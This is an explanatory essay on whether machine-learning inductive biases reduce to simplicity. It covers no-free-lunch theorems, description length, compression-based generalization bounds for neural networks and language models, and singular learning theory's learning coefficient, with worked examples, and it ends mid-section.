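# Inductive bias and parsimony: can one principle account for what learning systems prefer?

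## What an inductive bias is, and three claims made for parsimony

In machine learning, a learner is any procedure that takes examples and returns a rule for new cases, such as training a neural network. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner return one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. The learner is said to "prefer" that rule, but the word implies no intention. The oldest general account of which rule to pick is parsimony, or Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two equally good explanations. Researchers disagree about whether all inductive biases are forms of parsimony or whether several unrelated things go by that name.

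Suppose a learner sees three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and has to predict the value at x = 3. The rule y = x fits all three points and predicts 3. The rule y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) also fits, because the added term is zero at each point, but it predicts 9. A third rule, "take the remainder on dividing x by 3", fits too and predicts 0. The data don't determine which rule to use, and adding a fourth point would leave the same problem when predicting the fifth. Most people would pick the straight line, but they need a reason other than fit.

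The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias in 1980, which Gordon and desJardins quote in a 1995 survey. Bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. This definition is broad enough to cover both a considered belief about the world and an accident of how somebody wrote the software.

### Restrictions, preferences and priors

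A restriction bias rules some hypotheses out. For example, a learner that can only return straight lines will never predict 9 in the example above. A preference bias only ranks hypotheses. Mitchell (1997), in *Decision Tree Learning*, illustrates this with ID3, an algorithm that sorts examples through a tree of questions about their attributes. Its trees can express every possible labelling, so ID3 excludes nothing. But it grows its tree from the top and stops once it has classified the training examples correctly, so in practice it tends to return short trees.

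*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) builds a similar preference into polynomials. The learner may use any power of x but incurs a penalty of $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$ and γ is a number above 1, so higher powers are penalized more heavily. With γ = 2, the straight line through the three points has a penalty of 2, and the cubic that predicts 9 has a penalty of 62. Wilson describes the straight line as the fit with the lowest penalty, which is only roughly right when the coefficients are squared. Among cubics through the three points, the one with the lowest penalty, about 1.7, bends slightly and predicts about 2.5 at x = 3. This lowest-penalty curve approaches the line as γ grows.

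Bayesian statisticians express such preferences as a prior, the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees data. A restriction gives the excluded hypotheses a weight of zero. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, a 2026 paper, contrasts this with frequentist practice, where the statistician has no prior and introduces bias gradually by choosing which hypothesis to test next. Giving every possible function equal weight prevents learning, even though it seems to avoid bias altogether, and the no-free-lunch theorem makes the reason precise.

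Training error is the share of training examples that a rule gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong on fresh examples from the same source, and is used to estimate its error over the whole distribution of examples that source could produce. By Mitchell's definition, a rule overfits if another rule does worse on the training data but better over the whole distribution.

### Where a neural network gets its biases

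*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), traces a neural network's preferences to its optimiser, architecture, curriculum, tokenisation, regularisation and inference setup. It argues that these factors govern how the network acts on inputs unlike its training data.

Architecture is the easiest source of inductive bias to see. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, reuses the same weights at every position, so it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Regularisation is a deliberate addition to training, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. Data order matters because early training can have lasting effects, and AISI cite some evidence that it shapes biases irreversibly. Tokenisation cuts text into the chunks that a language model reads, and whether "1234" is one chunk or four affects which rules of arithmetic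 are easy to learn. Pretraining on a large general dataset works much like a prior for later training, which starts from the pretrained weights.

The optimiser's contribution is less obvious, but a model with two weights shows it. The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, and it has one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and in a linear model each adjustment is a multiple of the input. Weights that start at zero therefore stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and if training converges they stop at (1, 2). The weights (5, 0) fit the example equally well, but on a new input of (1, 0) they predict 5, while the weights (1, 2) predict 1.

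Gradient descent found the solution with norm √5 rather than the one with norm 5, and √5 is the smallest norm of any exact fit. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives the general argument. If the weights start at zero, they remain a combination of the training inputs, and when those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label. The preference for small weights therefore comes from the starting point and the update rule, not from an explicit instruction by the programmer.

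### No learner does without one

Could a learner rely on the data alone? Three yes-or-no inputs can be combined in eight ways, or rows, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions that label each row 0 or 1. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a case in which the learner has seen the labels of six rows. Only four functions still agree with the data, one for each way of labelling the two unseen rows. The learner might predict 0 for row 110 and 1 for row 111.

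| True labels of rows 110 and 111 | Learner's error on those rows |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1/2 |

The average is 1/2. Any other pair of predictions only reorders the values in the right-hand column, so a learner that extends the pattern in the six rows does no better on average than one that breaks it.

For any learner and any set of training inputs that leaves out at least one input, the learner's average error on the unseen inputs is exactly 1/2 when all functions from inputs to {0, 1} are weighted equally. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applied this result to cross-validation, which chooses the method that predicts held-out data best. By this standard, choosing the method that predicts held-out data worst is just as good. The result depends on counting each prediction as either right or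 wrong. Wolpert notes in an earlier working paper that some learners do beat others on average with squared error.

Critics object to equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because under it the labels already seen carry no information about the unseen ones. That seems right, and it makes the claim that all learners are equivalent less troubling.

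A different version of the theorem needs no averaging. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove that for every binary classification learner, and every training set size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task the learner can fail even though some function performs it without error. On that task, the learner has a probability of at least 1/7 of ending up with an error of at least 1/8. The proof pairs up functions that differ on a single unseen input. Both functions in a pair produce the same training data, so any prediction for that input is wrong for one of them. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has since formalised the result in a proof assistant.

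Despite the criticism, it remains true that a procedure that maps data to predictions has to favour some functions over others, and that this preference will make it perform worse on some tasks.

### The random-label experiment

For a long time, the textbook advice was to get the needed bias by restricting the class of models. Low capacity, meaning little flexibility to fit arbitrary labels, mathematically guarantees that training error is a fair guide to test error. Large neural networks have no such restriction, and Zhang and colleagues showed how flexible they are. They replaced every training label in standard image datasets with a random one, then trained the usual networks with the usual settings. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. The figures below are for runs without weight decay, dropout (randomly switching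 off parts of the network during training) or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images).

| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

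Random labels leave nothing to learn, so test accuracy falls to chance. Surprisingly, the CIFAR-10 network still memorised 50,000 random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true ones. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. The researchers prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that comes to about 102,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.6 million in the small Inception network.

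Each network has the same architecture, optimiser and parameter count in both rows, so how much it can fit cannot by itself explain why it generalises in one and not the other. The network that scored 85.75% could almost certainly have represented a different function with a perfect training score and a test score at chance, but training did not produce that function. Explicit regularisation only partly explains this, since switching on weight decay and random cropping raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three points, to 89.05%, and the network was already doing well without them.

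Wilson denies that any of this is mysterious. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that puts a prior directly on functions, also fits noisy labels perfectly on CIFAR-10 and still generalises reasonably. Wilson thinks a learner needs a flexible set of hypotheses and a preference for the simple ones among those that fit. Zhang and colleagues had concluded their paper by saying that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple. Much of the disagreement since has been about whether such a measure exists.

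### What "simple" refers to

At least six properties go by the name in this literature:

- Few parameters: the rule has few adjustable numbers.
- Small norm: the weights are small overall, for instance in the sum of their squares.
- Smoothness: the output changes gradually as the input changes.
- Short description: a short program or code is enough to write the rule down, an idea that Kolmogorov complexity and minimum description length (MDL) make exact.
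- Low capacity: the class of models cannot fit arbitrary labels. This belongs to the class and not to any one rule in it.
- Large parameter volume: many different settings of the weights compute the same rule, or very nearly the same.

Measures of simplicity can disagree even in tiny cases. In the three-point example, the straight line has the fewest non-zero coefficients, but the slightly bent cubic has the smaller weighted norm, and the two make different predictions.

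### Three claims

Arguments for parsimony often run together three claims that call for quite different evidence:

1. One can rewrite every inductive bias as a preference for simplicity.
2. Real learners prefer what is simple by one common measure.
3. That preference is why they generalise.

The claim about rewriting is the easiest of the three to accept, but also the hardest to use. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, accept that in principle any bias counts as a simplicity bias of some kind because it narrows the possibilities, but they doubt that the label is then useful. The usual argument for short hypotheses is that there are few of them, so one that fits the data is unlikely to do so by coincidence. Mitchell had already pointed out that the same reasoning favours any small set, such as the decision trees that have a prime number of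 nodes and use attributes beginning with Z. A learner that prefers those trees would be parsimonious in a suitably chosen language. If the rewriting works for that learner too, it cannot be used to identify which learners will predict well.

Experiments can test a common measure of simplicity, provided that researchers fix the measure before looking at the results. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) did this for number sequences in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They defined simple languages for generating sequences, so that they could directly measure how long an expression each sequence needs, and then looked at the probabilities that language models assign. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave exponentially higher probability to the less complex sequences, and its larger versions showed a stronger preference for them. Untrained models with random weights also showed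 a preference for simplicity. These results are evidence because they could have come out otherwise, but they cover only one measure on one kind of object.

Even a learner with a proven preference may owe its success to something else. Zhang and colleagues fitted the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with the minimum-norm solution, the one that gradient descent favours in linear models, and got a test error of 1.2%. When they first passed the images through a standard filter, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390 and the error halved. The comparison is loose, because filtering changes the space in which the norm is measured, but it suggests that a small norm does not by itself explain good prediction. More generally, Sterkenburg and colleagues say they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation without a further assumption about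 the problem. Wilson thinks existing theory already makes this connection, through bounds that add a model's training error to a term for its compressed size. The results for networks trained on random labels limit how much either side can attribute to the learner alone. These networks had the same architecture and optimiser as the networks that did well, and so presumably much the same bias, but they predicted at chance because of the labels.

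## The case that every bias is a preference for short descriptions

The case for a single principle begins with coding theory, where every prior corresponds to a code that gives the shortest code words to the hypotheses with the most weight. On its own, this correspondence only restates a prior in terms of code length. Defenders of the view also make the empirical claim that real data and the networks that fit them have short descriptions.

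### Priors as codes

A code assigns each hypothesis a string of bits, called a code word. In a prefix code, no code word is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends without a separator. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of three symbols with the code words 0, 10 and 11. If 01 replaced 11, this would no longer be a prefix code, because 0 is the beginning of 01.

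Short words are scarce. Once 0 is a code word, no other word can start with 0, which removes half of all possible strings. The word 10 removes another quarter, and in general a word of L bits removes a share of $2^{-L}$. These shares can't overlap, so every prefix code satisfies Kraft's inequality:

$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1$$

The converse also holds: if a list of lengths satisfies the inequality, some prefix code has those lengths. A code therefore gives a prior, $p(h) = 2^{-L(h)}$, and the inequality keeps its total weight at or below 1. A prior gives a code with lengths $L(h) = -\log_2 p(h)$, rounded up, which can only reduce the sum. A hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/8 gets a 3-bit codeword, and one with a weight of 1/1,024 gets a 10-bit codeword. If a restriction bias excludes a hypothesis, its prior weight is 0 and its codeword is infinitely long.

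Penalties also translate into code lengths, because Bayesians read a penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior, up to a constant. In Wilson's polynomial example, the straight line has a penalty of 2 and the cubic that predicts 9 has one of 62, so the line has $e^{60}$ times the prior weight. The cubic's code word is therefore 60/ln 2 (about 87) bits longer than the line's, if both sets of coefficients are written to the same precision.

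No code can make every string short, which is the no-free-lunch theorem's lesson in terms of bits. Fewer than $2^{n-k}$ strings are shorter than n − k bits, so a code can shorten fewer than one in $2^k$ of the strings of length n by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is under one in a million.

So far, the argument gives no reason to prefer one bias over another. Even Mitchell's strange example, decision trees with a prime number of nodes, has short descriptions in some code. The view can help explain which learners predict well only if the code is not tailored to the answer.

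### The shortest program

The usual candidate is a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits:

- 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print.
- The results of tossing a fair coin, for which there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself.
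- A sequence with about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. A code that exploits the imbalance gets it down to roughly 7,200 bits.

The choice of language changes the length of the shortest program for x by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. Suppose p is the shortest program for x in language B. Someone working in language A can put a c-bit interpreter for B in front of p, so $K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c$. The same argument works in the other direction with another constant. This result is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. The constant is negligible for long sequences, but Grünwald warns that the theorem is of little help for small samples, where the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

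K is also uncomputable, since no program can find the shortest program for every x. But the length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x), and upper limits are enough to prove results about error.

Ray Solomonoff turned K into a prior by giving each hypothesis a weight of $2^{-K(h)}$, with the programs forming a prefix code so that the total stays at or below 1. The important property of this prior is dominance. Take any other prior P that a program can compute. One way to specify h is to write the program for P, which takes K(P) bits, and then give the code word for h in the code that corresponds to P, which takes about $-\log_2 P(h)$ bits. The shortest program for h can't be longer than that, so

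$$K(h) \le -\log_2 P(h) + K(P) + c$$

Encoding a hypothesis with Solomonoff's prior therefore takes at most K(P) + c more bits than encoding it with a specialist prior P, where K(P) is the length of the shortest description of P and c is a constant. This is probably the best formal reason for thinking that one bias contains the rest, because the bound holds for every computable prior and the extra bits do not grow with the hypothesis.

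Solomonoff's method keeps every program that is consistent with the data and averages their predictions. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) uses a coin example to show how this differs from picking the best hypothesis. The coin's probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence makes 1/3 twice as likely. The best single hypothesis predicts heads with probability 1/3, but the best prediction is the weighted average, 4/9. If a computable process generates the data, the expected squared errors of Solomonoff's predictor have a finite sum over an endless sequence, with an upper limit proportional to the length of the shortest program for the process.

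### Minimum description length

Solomonoff's method is uncomputable, so minimum description length replaces its universal language with codes whose lengths can be computed. By Bayes's rule, the most probable hypothesis H given data D maximises p(D|H) × p(H), and therefore minimises $-\log_2 p(D|H) - \log_2 p(H)$. The first term can be read as the number of bits needed to encode the data given the hypothesis, and the second as the number needed to encode the hypothesis itself.

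Take the lopsided sequence above, and suppose that exactly 2,000 of its 10,000 bits are 1s.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data given it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | a few | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Coin that gives 1 a fifth of the time | about 10 | about 7,220 | about 7,230 |
| Exactly this sequence | about 10,000 | 0 | about 10,000 |

MDL picks the biased coin, because a hypothesis that memorises the sequence fits perfectly but takes as long to describe as the sequence itself. MDL therefore does more than break ties between hypotheses that fit equally well, since it selects a worse fit when the hypothesis is shorter by enough to make up for it. Vitányi and Li show that the ideal version, which uses K as the code length for both the hypothesis and the data given the hypothesis, agrees with Bayesian reasoning from Solomonoff's prior, provided that the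 data look random relative to the chosen hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis captures every pattern in them.

Grünwald defends MDL as a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. He thinks critics misread it when they ask why simple models should be true in a complicated world. Suppose the data follow $y = e^x$ plus noise. No polynomial equals $e^x$, but MDL picks a low-degree polynomial when there are few points and raises the degree as more arrive, and the chosen polynomials get closer to the curve. A high-degree polynomial fitted to a handful of points would follow the noise and could predict terribly, even though high-degree polynomials can approximate $e^x$ more closely.

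### A bound on error

One can make precise the sense in which short hypotheses are safe. Fix a hypothesis h before seeing any data. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on n independent examples by more than ε is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. But a learner chooses h after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every hypothesis at once. The trick is to allow each hypothesis its own failure probability, δ × p(h). These allowances add up to at most δ. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to the allowance and solving for ε, with $p(h) = 2^{-K}$ for a hypothesis of K bits, gives

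$$\text{error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a 10,000-bit hypothesis, 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 6,931 + 3. Dividing by 200,000 gives 0.0347, and the square root is about 0.19. If this hypothesis gets 5% of its training examples wrong, its true error is at most about 24%, with 95% confidence. Four times as many examples would halve the gap between the training error and this bound.

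The formula doesn't include the number of weights in the model or the capacity of the class, and the proof doesn't assume that the world is simple. Wilson stresses that the bound can be evaluated with any prior that doesn't depend on the data, even one the training procedure never used. A poor choice of prior only makes the bound loose.

For a neural network, the bound is very loose if the code simply lists every weight. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has about 1.6 million weights, which take 51 million bits at 32 bits each. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the bound on the gap comes to about 19, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. To bring the bound below 1, somebody would have to describe the network in fewer than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

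### Compressing trained networks

Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed a trained network, measured its compressed size and put that size into the bound. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, achieved much greater compression by preparing for it during training. They set the full list of weights to $\theta = \theta_0 + Pw$, where $\theta_0$ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter list of numbers. Training adjusts only w. They then round the entries of w to a few learned values and store them with a code that uses fewer bits for common values. The description must also include any settings they tuned, such as the length of w.

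Lotfi and colleagues' smallest useful network for MNIST takes 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. With 60,000 training images, the formula above gives a gap of about 0.13. They use a sharper version and get a bound of 11.6% on the total error. The table compares their bounds with the earlier ones and with guessing.

| Dataset | Error from guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, starting from a pretrained network |
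|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | – |

These are real guarantees for networks with far more weights than training images, which classical theory could not provide, but they are weak. They guarantee an error of at most 58% on CIFAR-10, while the small Inception network achieved 14%, and they apply to the compressed network rather than the ordinary one.

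When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the error bound was 100% at every level of compression. Networks with short descriptions couldn't fit the training data, and networks that could fit it took more bits to describe than the labels did. Defenders of short descriptions can therefore answer the puzzle that Zhang and colleagues posed by arguing that true labels, unlike random ones, have a short description that training can find.

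The last column of the table shows the effect of using pretraining as a prior. If $\theta_0$ comes from a network trained on ImageNet, w only has to describe the change from $\theta_0$, which takes fewer bits. But Lotfi and colleagues point out that this description length leaves out whatever the network learned in pretraining. They demonstrate the problem by using part of CIFAR-10's own training set to choose the prior, which lowers the bound to 16.6%. Nearly all the learning has then moved into the prior, so the bound is little more than a check on held-out data.

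*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for language model pretraining. It measures the average number of bits that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, needs to encode each token of text.

| GPT-2 small | Bound, bits per token | Held-out text, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed version | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Ordinary version | 70.76 | 4.35 |
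| Guessing | 15.62 | – |

So the guarantee covers a compressed model that is much worse than the one people would use and often writes ungrammatical text. The reported bounds in bits improve only slightly with model size (12.01 bits at 849 million weights), and the bounds on how often the model's top guess is wrong show no clear trend.

Later work has narrowed the gap. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats each token as a data point, where the earlier bounds counted whole documents. This gives so many more data points that milder compression is enough, and the models it covers write coherent text. Two more papers extend the method to later stages of training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training on automatically checkable tasks, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation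 Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that grade other models' answers. Both count only the bits needed to describe the change to a pretrained model, so what the model learned in pretraining again adds nothing to the description length.

All of these code lengths are upper bounds that depend on the chosen compression scheme. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) takes a step towards a less ad hoc measure by proving that description-length objectives exist for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with a guarantee like the one for Kolmogorov complexity. The guarantee is that, as resources grow, no other computable measure compresses better by more than an additive constant.

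### Symmetries as savings

Defenders of the single principle count even the position-independence of convolutional networks as a preference for short descriptions, because a symmetry saves bits. Eight lights in a ring, each on or off, have 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, so an arbitrary rule that labels each arrangement yes or no takes 256 bits to write down. If turning the ring never changes the label, the arrangements fall into 36 groups and the rule takes 36 bits, plus a short statement of the symmetry. A learner that prefers short descriptions will therefore prefer the symmetric rule whenever it fits the data, even if nobody built the symmetry into the learner.

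Symmetries have short descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues note that a few lines of code can express translations or rotations, and that someone has written a near state-of-the-art vision model in 280 characters using a standard software library. At 8 bits per character, that is 2,240 bits.

If this account is right, a symmetric architecture should compress better only when the data share its symmetry. Lotfi and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network and a plain fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network had the shorter description and the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels to destroy the spatial layout, the convolutional network became much less compressible and its bound became worse than the plain network's. The plain network was unaffected because it had never used the layout. In a similar test, networks with built-in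 rotational symmetry compressed better on rotated digits. This is good evidence that description length depends on how well the architecture matches the data. It doesn't show that convolution is only a preference for brevity, since the researchers chose the architecture and the bound is calculated with it fixed.

The same researchers argued that the optimiser matters less than is often assumed. Stochastic gradient descent uses a random batch of examples at each step, and many people think this randomness is why it finds solutions that generalise. Training on the whole dataset at every step gave nearly the same bound on CIFAR-10 (75.3%, against 74.7% with random batches) and a slightly better one on MNIST.

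Wilson concludes that a learner should allow every hypothesis but prefer some of them, an approach he calls "soft inductive biases". He argues that ruling hypotheses out is unnecessary and often harmful. In terms of code lengths, an exception to the rule should add only finitely many bits to the description. In his polynomial experiments, a 15th-degree polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher powers did at least as well as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, on three problems and at every sample size he tried.

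He also cites work on networks that have a symmetric pathway and an unrestricted one that is penalized more heavily. On molecules, whose properties don't change when they rotate, these networks often matched networks with the symmetry built in. Where the symmetry was only approximate or missing, they did much better. Trained vision Transformers can also treat shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks do, because practical convolutional networks slightly break their shift symmetry when they sample an image. Wilson connects this to what he sees as the Transformer's soft preference for compression, though the finding would also fit other explanations.

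### Why one preference might serve widely

A short hypothesis is useless if its training error is high, so the argument also requires that real problems have short solutions that fit the data. Goldblum and colleagues argue that they do. A classifier that assigns probabilities to labels can also compress them, because labels with high probability need few bits. One can store a dataset's labels by writing down the classifier and then the extra bits needed to recover the labels from its predictions. If the total is well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly, this proves that the labels are compressible.

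For random labels, by contrast, Goldblum and colleagues prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. With high probability, no classifier can save more bits on uniformly random labels than it takes to describe the classifier, apart from a small term. A 10,000-bit classifier can therefore save at most about a tenth of the bits needed to record 100,000 random yes-or-no labels, and at most about a hundredth for a million labels.

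Almost all the datasets in Wolpert's average are of this hopeless kind. But trained networks compress the labels of real datasets, often greatly, so real problems can't be a uniform sample of possible ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single learner with a flexible set of hypotheses and a preference for low complexity can do well across many fields, and they support this with tests of image networks on data unrelated to images.

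The paper argues that experts need not choose a suitable bias for each problem. Suppose an expert picks from 100 million models. Naming one of them takes about 27 bits. If a program instead tries them all on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best, the bound above limits the gap between its held-out error and its true error to about 2.4 percentage points, with 99% confidence (the paper gives a more cautious 3.4). A general learner could therefore include all the expert's models and need very little extra data, though it would take an absurd amount of computation.

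However, compressibility doesn't quite establish that every bias is a preference for short descriptions. Two datasets can both have short descriptions but share no structure, and a learner with limited time may find one description and miss the other.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

Solomonoff's ideal learner searches through programs, while gradient descent adjusts a long list of numbers. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, proposes that the two find similar solutions, and that deep learning succeeds because it is a tractable way to search for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data.

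His main example is a small Transformer that learns addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round to 0 at 113 as hours do on a clock. When trained on, say, 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, the network soon memorises them but does no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs jumps to nearly perfect. Researchers who examined the network's inner workings found that it had learned to represent the numbers as angles on circles and add the angles. A table of answers for the some 3,800 training pairs would take about 26,000 bits, at nearly 7 bits per answer. The angle method covers all 12,769 pairs with one short procedure.

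Furman also points to an image network in which a car detector combines the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. He calls the idea a hypothesis and admits that such clean examples are rare. In the addition example, the network is known to have switched methods because weight decay pushed it away from memorising, so the example is weaker evidence for a general preference for short programs.

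Artemy, a reader of the essay, objected in the comments that all networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights at the same precision, so they are all equally long as programs. Artemy suggested that training must therefore find simple functions, not short programs. Furman replied that the program a network effectively runs is a layer between its function and its list of weights. Dead neurons and redundant weights can make this program much smaller than the list, and he argued that gradient descent responds to it because gradient descent acts only on the implementation. He conceded that nobody yet has a precise definition of an "effective program", and agreed that a simplicity bias in the learner isn't enough, because real tasks must also have simple solutions.

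Artemy also objected to the whole case, asking why the choice of architecture and tricks such as data augmentation still matter so much if networks come with a universal preference for simplicity. Perhaps learners need some bias beyond algorithmic simplicity, or perhaps, Artemy added, the additive constant in Kolmogorov complexity matters more when the dataset is small.

The error bound shows how much more the choice of language matters on small datasets. Suppose that one language needs an extra 2,000 bits to express the right symmetry. With a million examples, those bits alone would account for a gap of about 0.03, which hardly matters. With 1,000 examples, they would account for a gap of 0.83, making the bound close to useless. A defender can say that a convolutional architecture supplies those bits in advance. Formally this is correct, because Lotfi and colleagues measure the length of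 a hypothesis with the architecture already given. But on small datasets, much of the bias then comes from whoever chose the architecture, and the preference for short descriptions only operates within that choice.

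## The case that the common principle is parameter volume, not shortness

A network's architecture determines how many settings of the weights compute each function, which gives a measure of the function's simplicity. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe made this idea precise in singular learning theory, in which a Bayesian learner favours solutions surrounded by a large volume of weight settings with nearly the same loss. Daniel Murfet, who applies the theory to neural networks, argues that such solutions need not have the shortest descriptions.

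### Many settings, one function

The model $y = w_1 w_2 x$ has two weights. The settings (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−3, −2) all give y = 6x, as do infinitely many others. Murfet explains in AXRP's *31* (2024), an AI safety podcast episode, that "degeneracy" means the map from parameters to models is not one-to-one, as here. Neural networks have a lot of degeneracy. For example, in a network whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged.

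Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the true parameters. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks are generally singular, so the classical formulas for model complexity give wrong answers for them.

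### The learning coefficient

Take a solution w\*, and let K(w) be the excess loss at a nearby setting w, meaning its loss minus the loss at w\*. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose excess loss is at most ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

where c is a constant, the exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which matters much less. With a low λ, the volume shrinks slowly, so there are many ways to be almost as good as w\*.

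Three tiny models show how λ works. In each, the correct output is always 0, the loss is squared error, and the inputs are uncorrelated with a mean square of 1. The last two columns give the share of parameter settings between −1 and 1 whose excess loss is at most ε.

| Model | Excess loss | Volume V(ε) | λ | Share at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ | $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
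| $y = w_1w_2x$ | $w_1^2w_2^2$ | $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(2 + \log 1/\varepsilon)$ | 1/2 | 5.6% | 0.10% |
| $y = w^2x$ | $w^4$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 10% | 1% |

For the first model, the good settings form a disc of radius √ε around the origin. For the second, they form a cross along the two axes, because either weight can take any value as long as the other is near zero. The volume of the cross includes a logarithm, so m = 2. The third model has a single weight, and its loss is so flat near zero that the interval of good settings shrinks only tenfold when ε shrinks ten-thousandfold.

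For two weights, λ can be found without computing areas. Each term of the excess loss gives a point whose coordinates are its exponents. These points, the lines joining them, and everything above and to the right form a region. If the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. The term $w_1^2w_2^2$ gives the point (2, 2), so λ = 1/2. The terms of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ give (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the line between them crosses the diagonal at (1, 1), so λ = 1. Some polynomials need a change of variables first, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give the first algorithm that finds this change in every case. They applied the algorithm to small networks that reuse the same weights in each layer and found that λ can fall as the network gets deeper.

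In general, a direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, a direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction in which it stays constant adds nothing. A regular model with d parameters therefore has λ = d/2. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves that for some solutions of networks built from polynomials, λ is half the number of parameters left after subtracting the dimensions of the network's symmetries. The model $y = w_1w_2x$ fits this pattern when the true slope is 6. It has two weights and one symmetry, which multiplies one weight and divides the other by the same number, so λ = (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2.

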